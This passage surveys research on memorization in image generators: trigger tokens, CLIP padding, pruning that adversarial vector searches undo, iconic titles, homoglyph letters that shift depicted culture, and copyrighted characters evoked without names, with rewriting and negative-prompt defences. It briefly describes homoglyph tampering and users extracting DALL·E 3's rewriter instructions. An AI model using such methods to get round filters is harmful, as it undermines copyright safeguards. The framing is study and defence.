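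If guidance drives the copying, delaying it should help prevent it. In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) started generating images without guidance and switched it on later. For a headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show, switching it on at noise level 779 (the levels count down from about 1,000) still produced the memorized image, but waiting one more step, until 759, produced a new one. The researchers call the region where guidance leads to the copy an attraction basin. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the point at which generation leaves this basin varies with both the prompt and the starting noise.

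On the 500 prompts, the delay reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.55 to 0.30. But the 95th percentile fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, so at least one picture in 20 was still very close to a training image. Either the method missed the exit point for those prompts or strong early guidance is not the whole explanation.

### Names as triggers

To find a prompt's trigger tokens, the ones that do most to bring about the copy, Wen and colleagues calculated how sensitive the prompt's pull is to a small change in each token's vector e_i:

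score of token i = (1/T) Σ ‖∇_{e_i} ‖ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t)‖‖

Each token's score is based on a gradient, which is large when a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the prompt's pull on the image. Replacing the two highest-scoring tokens in a prompt could stop the model from copying the training image, while extensive changes to the other words did not. In one example, the model still copied the image after the artist's name was removed. Some of the tokens that triggered copying were symbols or words that looked trivial.

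Names are nevertheless common. Jain and colleagues remark that the triggers in the 500 prompts are noticeably often nouns, such as celebrity and film names, with little or no further description. They don't give a count, but published examples fit this pattern, such as the headline "Emma Watson to play Belle in Disney's Beauty and the Beast". The lists of memorized prompts also include "Mothers influence on her young hippo", which names nobody. Celebrity headlines may be common in these lists simply because many websites print the same headline with the same photograph.

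Blocking one word also doesn't reliably prevent copying. Wen and colleagues report that Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but that other prompts could still produce them.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, looked for triggers inside the image model. The text encoder adds a marker before the first word and another after the last, then fills the remaining positions with padding. For ordinary prompts, an average of more than 80% of the cross-attention went to the opening marker, which carries no information about the words after it, so the network was largely ignoring the text. For memorized prompts, much more of the attention went to a few other tokens and stayed there until the end of image generation.

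The researchers then hid tokens from the network one by one, starting with those that received the least attention and always keeping the opening marker. With 60% of the tokens hidden, memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 barely changed, while ordinary ones changed considerably. Past 90%, the memorized pictures changed faster. A copy therefore depends on a minority of the tokens. The main attention patterns also appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

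### The words or the end of the prompt

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the names do not make up this minority in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's CLIP encoder processes text from left to right, so a token's vector can reflect only that token and those before it. The closing marker comes after all the words, and CLIP was trained to represent the whole text with that marker's vector alone. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then pads the prompt to 77 positions by repeating the closing marker. All the memorized prompts known from earlier research have fewer than 40 tokens, so the image model receives each one with more than 30 near-copies of the vector that summarizes it.

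Kim and No collected 458 prompts that reliably produce exact copies, altered the vectors after encoding, and compared each result with the picture from the unaltered vectors:

| Change | Average SSCD similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank out the closing marker only | 0.95 |
| Blank out the words | 0.42 |
| Blank out the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank out the closing marker and the padding | 0.04 |
| Replace the words and the padding with the closing marker | 0.49 |

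They also swapped the vectors for the closing markers between prompts, which did not visibly change the picture. When they swapped the padding vectors as well, the picture changed to match the other prompt, even though the vectors for the original words were still in place.

Kim and No's conclusion that the words' own vectors play a minor role is a little too strong. A similarity of 0.42 is below 0.5, the level they require for a copy, so blanking out the words usually kept the general composition but not the exact image. Blanking out vectors also gives the network input unlike anything in its training, which may explain some of the collapse without padding. A gentler test, in which they padded the prompts with exclamation marks instead of closing markers, is more convincing. Similarity fell to 0.14, while the pictures kept their quality and still matched the prompts.

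This does not necessarily conflict with the cross-attention evidence. Ren and colleagues' "trigger tokens" include the closing marker and the padding, and they found that exact copies depend on these more than other copies do. Their masking test is also compatible with this. Hiding 60% of the 76 tokens after the opening marker leaves about 30, and since memorized prompts average 20 tokens or fewer, all 30 could be padding. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, had already noticed that the copied parts of a picture show unusual attention to the final text token in the last step.

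A name in the prompt can also determine whether the model reproduces a training image, even if the vector at the name's position matters little after encoding. This is because the encoder has already carried the name's influence into the vectors for the closing marker and the padding. Changing "Ann Graham Lotz" to another name changes all of those vectors, whereas blanking out only the three words' vectors leaves the closing marker and padding vectors intact. Kim and No accept the earlier findings about trigger tokens for this reason.

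The kind of copy also matters. For retrieval and template copies, Ren and colleagues found that attention shifts toward words that a group of similar prompts share, such as the standard wording of a shop's product descriptions. Kim and No left such copies out of their main experiments. When they tried their remedy (exclamation marks, with the closing marker blanked out) on all 500 of Webster's prompts, it left an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.08 for exact copies. This gap is to be expected if the other kinds rely more on the words, although some of the 500 prompts are faulty.

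The two accounts still differ on how much padding contributes to copying. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with repeated closing markers, while version 2.1 uses a neutral token. Kim and No argue that this change, more than the removal of duplicates, explains why version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies. Both changes came together, so comparing the versions can't separate their effects. Both Somepalli and colleagues and Jain and colleagues got version 2.1 to copy by fine-tuning it on 10,000 images with the neutral padding in place, so a model can copy without repeated closing markers, though they may make copying easier in version 1.4.

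### Whether the image has a location

If a few neurons held each memorized image, a developer could remove them without changing the rest of the model. Two methods attempt roughly this. NeMo disables selected neurons in the cross-attention layers, and a method based on Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models, deletes individual weights elsewhere in the network. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), some of whom had developed NeMo, tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

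The original prompts reproduced 98% of the memorized images in the test before any removal, 20% after NeMo, and none after Wanda. A search for other input vectors, which need not correspond to anything a user could type, recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

A long enough search can make the model draw almost any picture, so recovering the memorized images would prove little without a control. The same limited search almost never produced images the model had not memorized, and reliably reproducing one of those took more than ten times as many steps. The model therefore still held information about the memorized images after the removal.

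Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that an image has no single location in the network that could be removed. Vectors that produce the same image lie far apart and activate the network differently, and the two methods select different weights for the same image. The deleted parts do seem to help produce the image from its usual caption, because deleting them stopped most or all of the original prompts from working. That may be enough for a company that lets customers enter only text, but not for a developer who publishes the model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can supply vectors directly. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning the whole network against such vectors.

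### Newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose version 1.4 because no other model has a comparable public set of memorized prompts. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux for memorization, and they also used version 1.4.

The findings about CLIP's closing marker may not apply to newer models with other text encoders, but the effects of duplicates and distinctive captions do not depend on a particular encoder. Rewriting captions by machine could therefore make copying more or less likely. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, giving each duplicated image several machine-written captions reduced copying, but giving each image a single detailed caption led to more copying than using a generic one.

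## Titles, periods and scripts as cultural cues

Ordinary words can call up a particular picture, much as a person's name does. Image generators typically respond to the prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon" with a prism splitting a beam of light into a rainbow, the cover of Pink Floyd's 1973 album of that name. A reader who had never heard of the band would expect a lunar landscape. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, call such a culturally shared link between a phrase and a picture "multimodal iconicity".

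The words of a title keep their everyday meanings, and a user may well intend them, whereas a name like "Jodie Foster" means little apart from the people who bear it.

### Measuring whether a title works

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic took their titles from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and kept works with more than 20 links to wiki pages across languages. They used a program to remove titles that contained named entities, such as people and places, to leave titles made of ordinary words. The filter seems to have missed some, because the published examples include "Napoleon Crossing the Alps" and "Breakfast at Tiffany's". The final set has 767 titles, 374 from still works (paintings, album covers and photographs) and 393 from moving ones (films, television series and animation). About half of the works come from North America.

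Five models each generated ten pictures per title from a prompt containing only the title. A CLIP model compared each picture with a reference image of the work, and a similarity above 0.7 counted as recognition. This cutoff lies between the average similarity for two pictures of the same work (0.85) and for pictures of different works (0.47). A title's cultural reference alignment (CRA) is the share of its pictures that exceed the cutoff.

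A recognized picture may copy the original or redraw it. To tell these apart, the researchers cut each recognized picture into 16 patches and used another image model, DINOv3, to look for a close match to each patch anywhere in the reference. The share of patches with a match is the visual reuse score, VR. When the researchers pasted half of a reference image into an unrelated picture, VR averaged 0.51, and for a quarter it averaged 0.27, so the score tracks the copied area well. A third score, cultural reference transformation, combines the two:

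CRT = CRA × (1 − VR)

Suppose six of a model's ten pictures for "The Dark Side of the Moon" evoke the album cover, and an average of four of the 16 patches in each of those six match it. Then CRA is 0.6, VR is 0.25, and CRT is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. A model that evoked the cover nine times out of ten but copied half of it each time would also score 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, so CRT is hard to interpret without CRA and VR.

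Two models can treat the same title very differently. For the prompt "Pillars of Creation", the title of a Hubble telescope photograph of gas columns in space, all ten pictures from Google's Imagen 4 and all ten from Stable Diffusion 3 counted as recognized. But Imagen 4 reused the photograph throughout and had a CRT of 0, while Stable Diffusion 3 mostly redrew it and had a CRT of 0.73.

To compare whole models, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic counted a title as recognized if at least one of its ten pictures passed:

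| Model | Still works: recognized | Still works: reuse | Moving works: recognized | Moving works: reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.679 | 0.245 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.489 | 0.263 | 0.867 | 0.289 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.535 | 0.165 | 0.875 | 0.281 |
| SDXL | 0.572 | 0.214 | 0.684 | 0.191 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.623 | 0.281 | 0.816 | 0.212 |

The method partly explains the higher figures for moving works. A still work had one reference image, while a film or series had a set drawn from the top 50 Google Images results, and a generated picture had to resemble only one of them. Films also have famous characters, whom a model may draw even when the prompt doesn't name them.

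The automatic scores match human judgment fairly well. On 1,000 pairs of pictures, the recognition test matched people's judgments 91% of the time, and the reuse score correlated with their ratings at 0.71. The exact values are less reliable because they vary with the image encoder. With other encoders, Imagen 4's score for still works ranged from 0.574 to 0.651, although Imagen 4 always ranked first and Flux Schnell always ranked last.

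### Whose success

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic count a model as successful when it recognizes the cultural reference in a prompt. They therefore score a lunar landscape for "The Dark Side of the Moon" as a failure, along with the generic city scenes that Imagen 4 produced for "Lost in Translation". An astronomy teacher who wants a picture of the moon would count the lunar landscape as a success. For users like the teacher, the model that ranks highest in the table for still works is the most likely to depict the cultural reference instead of the literal subject.

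A picture that fails the recognition test is not necessarily a good literal one, so the table's scores can't simply be inverted to measure literal success. Because one picture in ten is enough for a title to count, someone who generates a single picture will see the famous image less often than the table suggests. How much this matters in practice also depends on how often real prompts contain such titles.

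### Changing the words

Replacing one word of a title with a synonym usually stopped models from producing the famous picture, which suggests that they rely more on the title's exact wording than on its meaning. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic had a language model make these replacements, turning "The Scream" into "The Shriek", for example. Among still works, the number of recognized titles fell from 233 to 73 for Imagen 4 and from 200 to 23 for Stable Diffusion 3. Across all five models and both kinds of work, between 12% and 34% of the titles were still recognized after the change.

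The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, as it does for a name. The astronomy teacher can probably get rid of the prism by typing "the far side of the moon", although the study doesn't report that phrase. Changing one word will not always work, since the title's other words remain, and for Imagen 4 about a third of the titles kept their effect.

A second test replaced the title with a plain description of the picture. For *The Scream*, the prompt described a painting of a figure on a bridge, clutching its face with its mouth open under a sky of red and orange waves. Recognition persisted for 82 of Imagen 4's 233 still works and 25 of Stable Diffusion 3's 200. The researchers take such cases as a sign that models can reproduce iconic pictures even when the wording changes. That reading is generous, because a good enough description could lead a model to a similar picture even if it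 had never trained on the original. The cases where recognition was lost are more informative. For most still works, a short title brought the picture closer to the original than a full-sentence description did.

Among the titles that survived either change, reuse fell. The new wording still evoked the work, but the models copied less of it.

### Why distinctive wording matters

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also examined how titles that work differ from those that don't, but only for Stable Diffusion 2. Because the model's exact training set is not public, they searched LAION-400M, a smaller open collection, as a stand-in. Text uniqueness measures how far a title's CLIP vector lies from those of the most similar captions in the collection. A title scores low if many captions have nearly the same meaning.

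The table gives Spearman correlations with recognition. These compare rankings, so 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Feature | Still works | Moving works |
|---|---|---|
| Text uniqueness | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Number of related training images | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Predicted memorability of the image | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Year of creation | −0.63 | −0.10 |

"The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" have low uniqueness. Both phrases occur often in the data, yet Stable Diffusion 2 almost never produced the painting or the album cover. The likely reason is that a work's share of the captions close to its title matters more than the number of captions it has. Suppose that 100,000 captions are close to "The Kiss" and that 2,000 of them, or 2%, accompany Klimt's painting. The rest accompany Rodin's sculpture, film stills and wedding photographs. A more unusual title that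 occurs only 300 times, always beside the same painting, has a share of 100%. These numbers are invented, but the example fits the earlier finding by Somepalli and colleagues about captions that single out one image.

The number of training images can still matter. The count in the table leaves out near-duplicates of the famous image, which earlier studies linked to copying. Among people's names, which are mostly distinctive, the number of images predicted likeness quite well.

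Age also complicates the results for still works, where the year of creation had a stronger correlation than text uniqueness and older works did better. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that the older works are mostly artworks, which websites reproduce more often. Paintings may also have more distinctive titles than album covers, and simple correlations cannot separate the two explanations. The moving works are better evidence that wording matters, since age makes little difference there and text uniqueness still has the strongest correlation.

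### Famous photographs and stubborn words

A picture that is famous among people does not necessarily have any special influence on a model. Van Noord and Garcia (2025), in *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, tested this with 26 of the best-known news and documentary photographs, all of which are in LAION-5B. They generated 7,800 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, using three kinds of prompt for each photograph: its usual name, the same name after "A photograph of", and a description of the scene.

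Van Noord and Garcia then ran the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures through a tool that estimates which training images influenced a generated one. The tool gave the famous photograph at least a 1% chance of having influenced the picture in 8 of the 26 cases when the prompt was the name, and in 18 when it was the description. For the descriptions, though, they note that the tool seemed to respond to similar subject matter even where the composition was quite different. Eight volunteers also looked at one picture per prompt and said whether they knew the image behind it. They said they did 13% of the time for names and 26% for descriptions.

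"A man on the moon" and "Raising the flag on Iwo Jima" were exceptions, and gave recognizable results with either prompt. When the prompt used the title of Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara, "Guerrillero heroico", none of the volunteers placed the resulting picture in the right historical setting, but all of them did when the prompt contained "Che Guevara".

These results are not directly comparable with the much higher recognition rates for titles in general, because the two studies measured recognition differently. The eight volunteers each had to know the original and recall it from a single picture. All were aged between 25 and 30, so some may never have seen the older photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic required only one picture in ten to pass a similarity test. Their collection also contains few news photographs, whose usual names, such as "Falling man" or "Situation room",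 are often made of very common words.

Sometimes one common word has a stronger association than the whole name. Dorothea Lange's "Migrant Mother" (1936) shows a destitute woman with her children during the Great Depression. According to van Noord and Garcia, the word "migrant" always produced people with dark skin, even in prompts for this photograph, and no volunteer recognized the result. Prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced cartoon-style or video-game-style pictures, which spoiled attempts to generate "Tank man", the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square.

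A single word can also override the meaning of a figure of speech. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) gave five image generators sentences such as "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", for which a model should draw an island and no dragon. A language model, GPT-5.5, scored each picture from 0 to 3 on how well it avoided turning the comparison into an object. Only 33.6% of the pictures got full marks, and 57.9% got 0 or 1. The five generators included current systems such as GPT-Image-2 and Grok Imagine, but the best of them was less than two points out of 100 ahead of DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022, on the study's overall score.

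The model misses the literal meaning of "The Dark Side of the Moon", and in the dragon example it takes the word literally when it shouldn't. Both errors make sense if the model relies on how captions and images were paired in its training data, which doesn't require working out what the writer meant. A caption with the word "dragon" nearly always accompanies a picture of a dragon, while a caption with the album's full title often accompanies a picture of a prism.

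### Periods bring their media with them

The name of a century tells a model when a scene takes place, and it also tends to determine what kind of picture comes out. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods in prompts of the form "A person listening to music in the 17th century". Three models produced 30,000 pictures, and a classifier trained on art images sorted them by medium. The prompts never mentioned one. The table gives the most common medium for a selection of the periods:

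| Period | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flux Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Engraving, 93% | Painting, 86% | Painting, 88% |
| 19th century | Engraving, 61% | Painting, 64% | Painting, 58% |
| 1930s | Black-and-white photo, 73% | Black-and-white photo, 79% | Black-and-white photo, 77% |
| 1970s | No clear leader | Color photo, 85% | Color photo, 91% |
| 21st century | Illustration, 83% | Color photo, 94% | Color photo, 84% |

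Photography did not exist in the 17th century, so online images labeled "17th century" are largely paintings and prints from the time. A model that responds to that label with an engraving has learned how people recorded the period. The result may suit a user who wants a period atmosphere, but a teacher who wants to show pupils that the past was as colorful as the present will have to work against this tendency.

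De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to override the visual styles that SDXL associates with historical periods by asking for "a photorealistic image" and adding "black and white image" as a negative prompt, a text that the sampler steers away from. The 17th-century images were still engravings 83% of the time. Far fewer of the 1930s images were black and white, but paintings became the most common result. For the 20th century as a whole, the share of illustrations rose from 35% to 82%.

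Given that last figure, the word "photorealistic" may have been part of the problem. It usually describes drawings, paintings and computer graphics that look like photographs, so it may cue the model to produce those media instead. Asking for "a color photograph" would be a fairer test of how fixed the tendency is. However, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite an earlier case of the same difficulty. In 2023, the scholar Fabian Offert described trying to get color images of fascist parades in the 1930s and receiving pictures that looked like early color film or colorized black-and-white photographs.

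Naming a period has less effect on the objects in the scene. Some pictures of 18th-century music lovers showed them wearing headphones, presumably because captions about listening to music often accompany pictures of people who wear them. An automatic check flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. These rates are rough, since the check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time.

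### One letter from another alphabet

A single character can act as a cultural cue, even when the user can't see the difference. Many alphabets have letters that look almost exactly like Latin ones but that computers encode differently. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues found that swapping one such letter into a prompt could change the culture shown in the picture. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek buildings, two of which looked like Athens. When they replaced the "o" in "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a look-alike from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script, the faces, clothes and jewelry changed to match the culture associated with that script.

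The cause lies mainly in the text encoder. Both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP, which learned mostly from English captions, where Greek letters are rare and probably appear with Greek subjects. Struppek and colleagues showed that CLIP gives letters from the same script similar vectors. They then subtracted a Latin letter's vector from a Korean or Arabic letter's vector and added the difference to the vector for an ordinary English prompt. The images shifted toward the corresponding culture, even though the prompt contained no foreign letters.

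The researchers also measured how closely CLIP associates each script's letters with words for the matching culture. The effect was large and statistically significant for all five scripts. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant effect. This makes sense, since a Greek letter is weak evidence of what an image shows when many of the captions are in Greek. Retraining the ordinary encoder to treat five look-alike characters as their Latin counterparts removed nearly all of the shift in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left image quality about the same.

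The association also depends on the model. The letter "ọ", with a dot below, occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages. When it appeared in the prompt, DALL-E 2 produced pictures with Vietnamese features, while Stable Diffusion produced pictures with African features.

In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) went further by adding whole strings of meaningless foreign letters to English prompts, as in "a photo of food йкуаскымдо", to test whether the characters alone convey a culture. Across six models and ten languages, they found that images matched prompts less reliably the more non-English text the prompts contained.

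All of these models are now old, and newer ones often use encoders trained on far more languages, so a single letter may matter less today. Struppek and colleagues were mainly worried about someone tampering with other people's prompts, for instance through a tool that offers to improve them. But people also have good reasons to use unusual letters. A Norwegian user may need the Scandinavian "Å" to spell a friend's name, and in the tests that letter turned the sunny city into one by the water, much like Bergen. A filter that accepted only plain Latin letters would prevent the tampering, but it would also keep that user from spelling the name correctly.

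## Characters that appear without being named

Image generators can produce a famous character from ordinary descriptive words, even when the prompt doesn't name the character. The prompt "videogame, plumber", for example, consistently yields Nintendo's Mario. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect anchoring. A user who wanted any plumber may end up publishing Nintendo's property without realizing it, and a filter that checks only for names will not catch the prompt.

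### Counting characters

He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, among them Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, SDXL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and OpenAI's DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. Most of their figures come from Playground v2.5, an open model they chose for its image quality.

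Their first measure, detection, is how many of the 50 characters appear in the pictures meant to show them. The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images, to identify which copyrighted character, if any, each picture contained. On a sample of 200 pictures, its answers matched the majority view of six judges, each a co-author, 82.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for, so the researchers left the name out.

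The second measure, consistency, estimates whether the picture still roughly matches the user's request. The researchers chose a general description for each character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and used another model to estimate the probability that the picture fit that description. The consistency score is the average of these probabilities over all 50 characters. A score of about 0.75 is high, and about 0.33 is low. Without this measure, a filter that always produced pictures unrelated to the request would look perfect.

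### Finding the words that work

To find anchoring words, He and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 50 keywords for each character, then ranked the keywords in two ways. The first, embedding similarity, measures how close a keyword's vector is to the vector for the character's name in the image generator's own text encoder. The second, co-occurrence, counts how many texts contain both the keyword and the name. They searched the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and three large collections of ordinary web text.

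Counting words in LAION's captions usually found the most effective ones, probably because image generators train mostly on similar captions rather than ordinary articles.

The table shows results for Playground v2.5. Most of the figures are averages over repeated runs, which is why they include fractions.

| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.33 |
| A 60-word description without the name | 21.00 |
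| 5 keywords chosen by co-occurrence in LAION | 19.67 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.00 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.00 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.67 |
| The name with one letter replaced at random | 8 |
| The name with three letters replaced at random | 1 |

The model draws about 60% of the characters when given their names. When given a 60-word description instead, it drew about 48% in the study's main experiment, somewhat more than in the run shown here. Five well-chosen words work nearly as well as the full description and better than ten words from the other list, so the choice of words can matter more than their number. With 20 keywords, the model draws almost as many characters as it does from their names.

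Some descriptions are also more likely than others to produce the character they describe. He and colleagues wrote 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by embedding similarity to the name. The closest descriptions produced about 24 characters, while the most distant produced 16.

### Why a typo fails where a description succeeds

Playground v2.5 generates Mario more readily from "videogame, plumber" than from "Marip", though a person would recognize the misspelled name faster. One wrong letter in the name cuts the number of characters the model generates from about 30 to 8, while adding an irrelevant word such as "dancing" to the correct name makes little difference.

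The pattern makes sense if the model has learned only which pieces of text tend to accompany Mario's look. A wrong letter can break his name into fragments that rarely or never appeared with a picture of him, so the name no longer evokes him, even though the model can still draw him. The words "videogame" and "plumber" reach the encoder intact. Most pictures captioned with "plumber" presumably show tradespeople, and most captioned with "videogame" show other games, but Mario must account for a large share of the few that combine both ideas. Guidance then amplifies the model's tendency to draw him.

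The association therefore seems to have many triggers, of which the name is only the most obvious. This agrees with the case of Thandiwe Newton, whose name worked in both spellings because thousands of captions contained the older one, whereas nobody captions pictures with random misspellings of "Pikachu". However, He and colleagues tested misspellings on only one model, from 2024, and a generator that uses a large language model as its encoder may handle typos better.

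### How much of the resemblance comes from the model

When a picture looks like Mario, the prompt may have described him in all but name, or the model may have supplied most of the likeness itself. Wang and Haverals (2025), in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, propose a score to help artists tell these cases apart. It compares the picture x with the character's name c and with the prompt p, using a CLIP model to place all three in the same vector space:

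PC-D = cos(x, c) − cos(x, p)

Suppose a picture made from the prompt "a plumber in a videogame" has a similarity of 0.31 to "Mario" and 0.33 to the prompt. Its score is the first similarity minus the second, or −0.02. A picture of some other plumber might have similarities of 0.18 and 0.33, for a score of −0.15. The first picture's higher score suggests that the model added more of Mario than the prompt specified. A second measure, name proximity, is the similarity between the prompt and the character's name. It estimates how explicitly the user requested the character.

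Wang and Haverals tested ten characters on Playground v2.5, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, with 200 prompts per model, and three people judged whether each picture resembled the character. They divided each model's pictures at the median of both numbers. For DeepFloyd IF, the share judged to resemble the character was:

| | Vague prompts | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| High PC-D | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Low PC-D | 19.0% | 21.4% |

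The difference between the rows is not very surprising, since the score rises with the picture's similarity to the character's name. The difference between the columns is more informative. Across all groups, 44 of the 101 pictures from vague prompts resembled the character, compared with 53 of the 99 from explicit ones, so vague wording reduced the risk only a little. However, these prompts all came from attempts to evoke the ten characters, so the rates don't show how often a typical user's prompts would produce a resemblance.

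The score has practical limits. An artist has to suspect a particular character before calculating the score, and CLIP can confuse Mario with his brother Luigi. Because the cutoff is the median, half of any model's pictures count as high, even if the model hardly ever draws a known character. The score's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across the three models, and GPT-4.1-mini's answers when simply asked about the resemblance generally matched those judgments better. Wang and Haverals reply that their score is meant to show where a likeness came from. Ten experienced users of image generators found it more useful for that purpose than the classifier's output.

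Batman and Spider-Man had resemblance rates of 76.7%, compared with 20% to 22% for Pikachu and Tinker Bell. According to Wang and Haverals, the number of training pictures did not explain the difference. It may exist because a muscular figure in a cape and mask already looks like Batman to most viewers.

### Leaving the characters out of the data

The most direct remedy would be to train a model without pictures of the characters, but these can end up in a dataset unintentionally. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licenses. The paper states that the training data contains no copyrighted imagery of the characters, yet it shows examples from the dataset for at least three of them. These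 are presumably photographs of costumes or merchandise, which the photographers could license without having any rights to the characters. The prompts named the characters and the guidance weights were high, from 10 to 20, so the generated pictures show that the model can draw the characters, but not that it often does so by accident.

### Rewriting the prompt

Many services change the prompt instead of the model. In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites each request before it reaches the image model. He and colleagues imitated this step with GPT-4, using instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's system and that may not match the real ones exactly. The instructions forbid mentioning or describing a copyrighted character and ask for a different character with, for example, another color or hairstyle.

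On Playground v2.5, rewriting reduced the number of detected characters from 30.33 to 14.33. The rewriting itself probably causes many of the remaining failures. When GPT-4 received the prompt "Mario", it removed the name and described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The rewriter has to stay close to the user's request, so without the name it describes the character's typical features, which also steer the image model toward him.

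He et al. counted how many of the five strongest LAION keywords appeared in the rewritten prompts. Prompts that still produced the character contained 0.667 of these words on average, compared with 0.387 for prompts that avoided it. A better rewriter would check its prompts against such a list.

### Steering away from the character

A negative prompt, which the sampler steers away from, takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

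guided prediction = ε(z, n) + s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z, n))

where n is the negative prompt and the other symbols mean the same as before. He and colleagues tried several negative prompts, with and without rewriting. The "10 keywords" are the top five from each of the two rankings.

| Negative prompt | Characters detected, original prompt | Characters detected, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 14.33 |
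| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 17.33 |
| "Copyrighted character" and 10 keywords | 23.33 | 7.00 |
| The character's name | 23.67 | 7.67 |
| The character's name and 10 keywords | 20.67 | 4.33 |

As a negative prompt, the phrase "copyrighted character" has no effect, probably because few captions describe pictures in those terms. The character's name removes about seven characters, whether the prompt is the original or a rewritten one. That is almost half of the characters that remain after rewriting, but less than a quarter of those that the original prompt produces. The formula suggests why most characters still appear when the prompt is their own name. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the difference in brackets is zero and the guided prediction is ε(z, "Mario"), so guidance has no effect and the sampler still draws Mario. After rewriting, the two texts differ,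 so the subtraction can steer the image away from Mario.

The combination also reduced detections on other models, from 33 to 1.67 on SDXL, from 33.67 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.67 to 4.67 on PixArt-α. The drop was smaller on VideoFusion, from 28.33 to 11.33.

On Playground v2.5, consistency rose from 0.75 with no remedy to 0.81 with both rewriting and filtering. Rewriting alone raised it to 0.80, most likely because a detailed prompt spells out the general traits that the score measures. The score does not reflect the disappointment of a user who wanted Mickey Mouse and got another cartoon mouse. It is a fairer test for a user who asked for a plumber without thinking of Mario.

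The best result optimistically assumes that the system always detects when a request might lead to a character such as Mario, so that it can put the character's name in the negative prompt. He and colleagues tested whether software could do this, using 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts.

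If one prompt in a hundred leads to a character, then among 10,000 prompts the detector would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 329. These wrong flags are less serious than they would be in a filter that refuses requests, since each one only adds a negative prompt. But the test used full descriptions, and a prompt as short as "videogame, plumber" gives a detector less information. Such short prompts are also the most likely to come from people who have no character in mind.

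Even adding the correct name to the negative prompt doesn't reliably keep an unnamed character from appearing. When the original prompt was a description, this reduced detections from 21 to 10.33. When the original prompt was five LAION keywords, the reduction was smaller, from 19.67 to 12.33.

### Choosing or building a generic substitute

Another approach makes several pictures and keeps the most ordinary one. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, measure how far each picture lies from the others and choose the one with the smallest average distance:

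y* = argmin over yᵢ of (1/(n − 1)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), for j ≠ i

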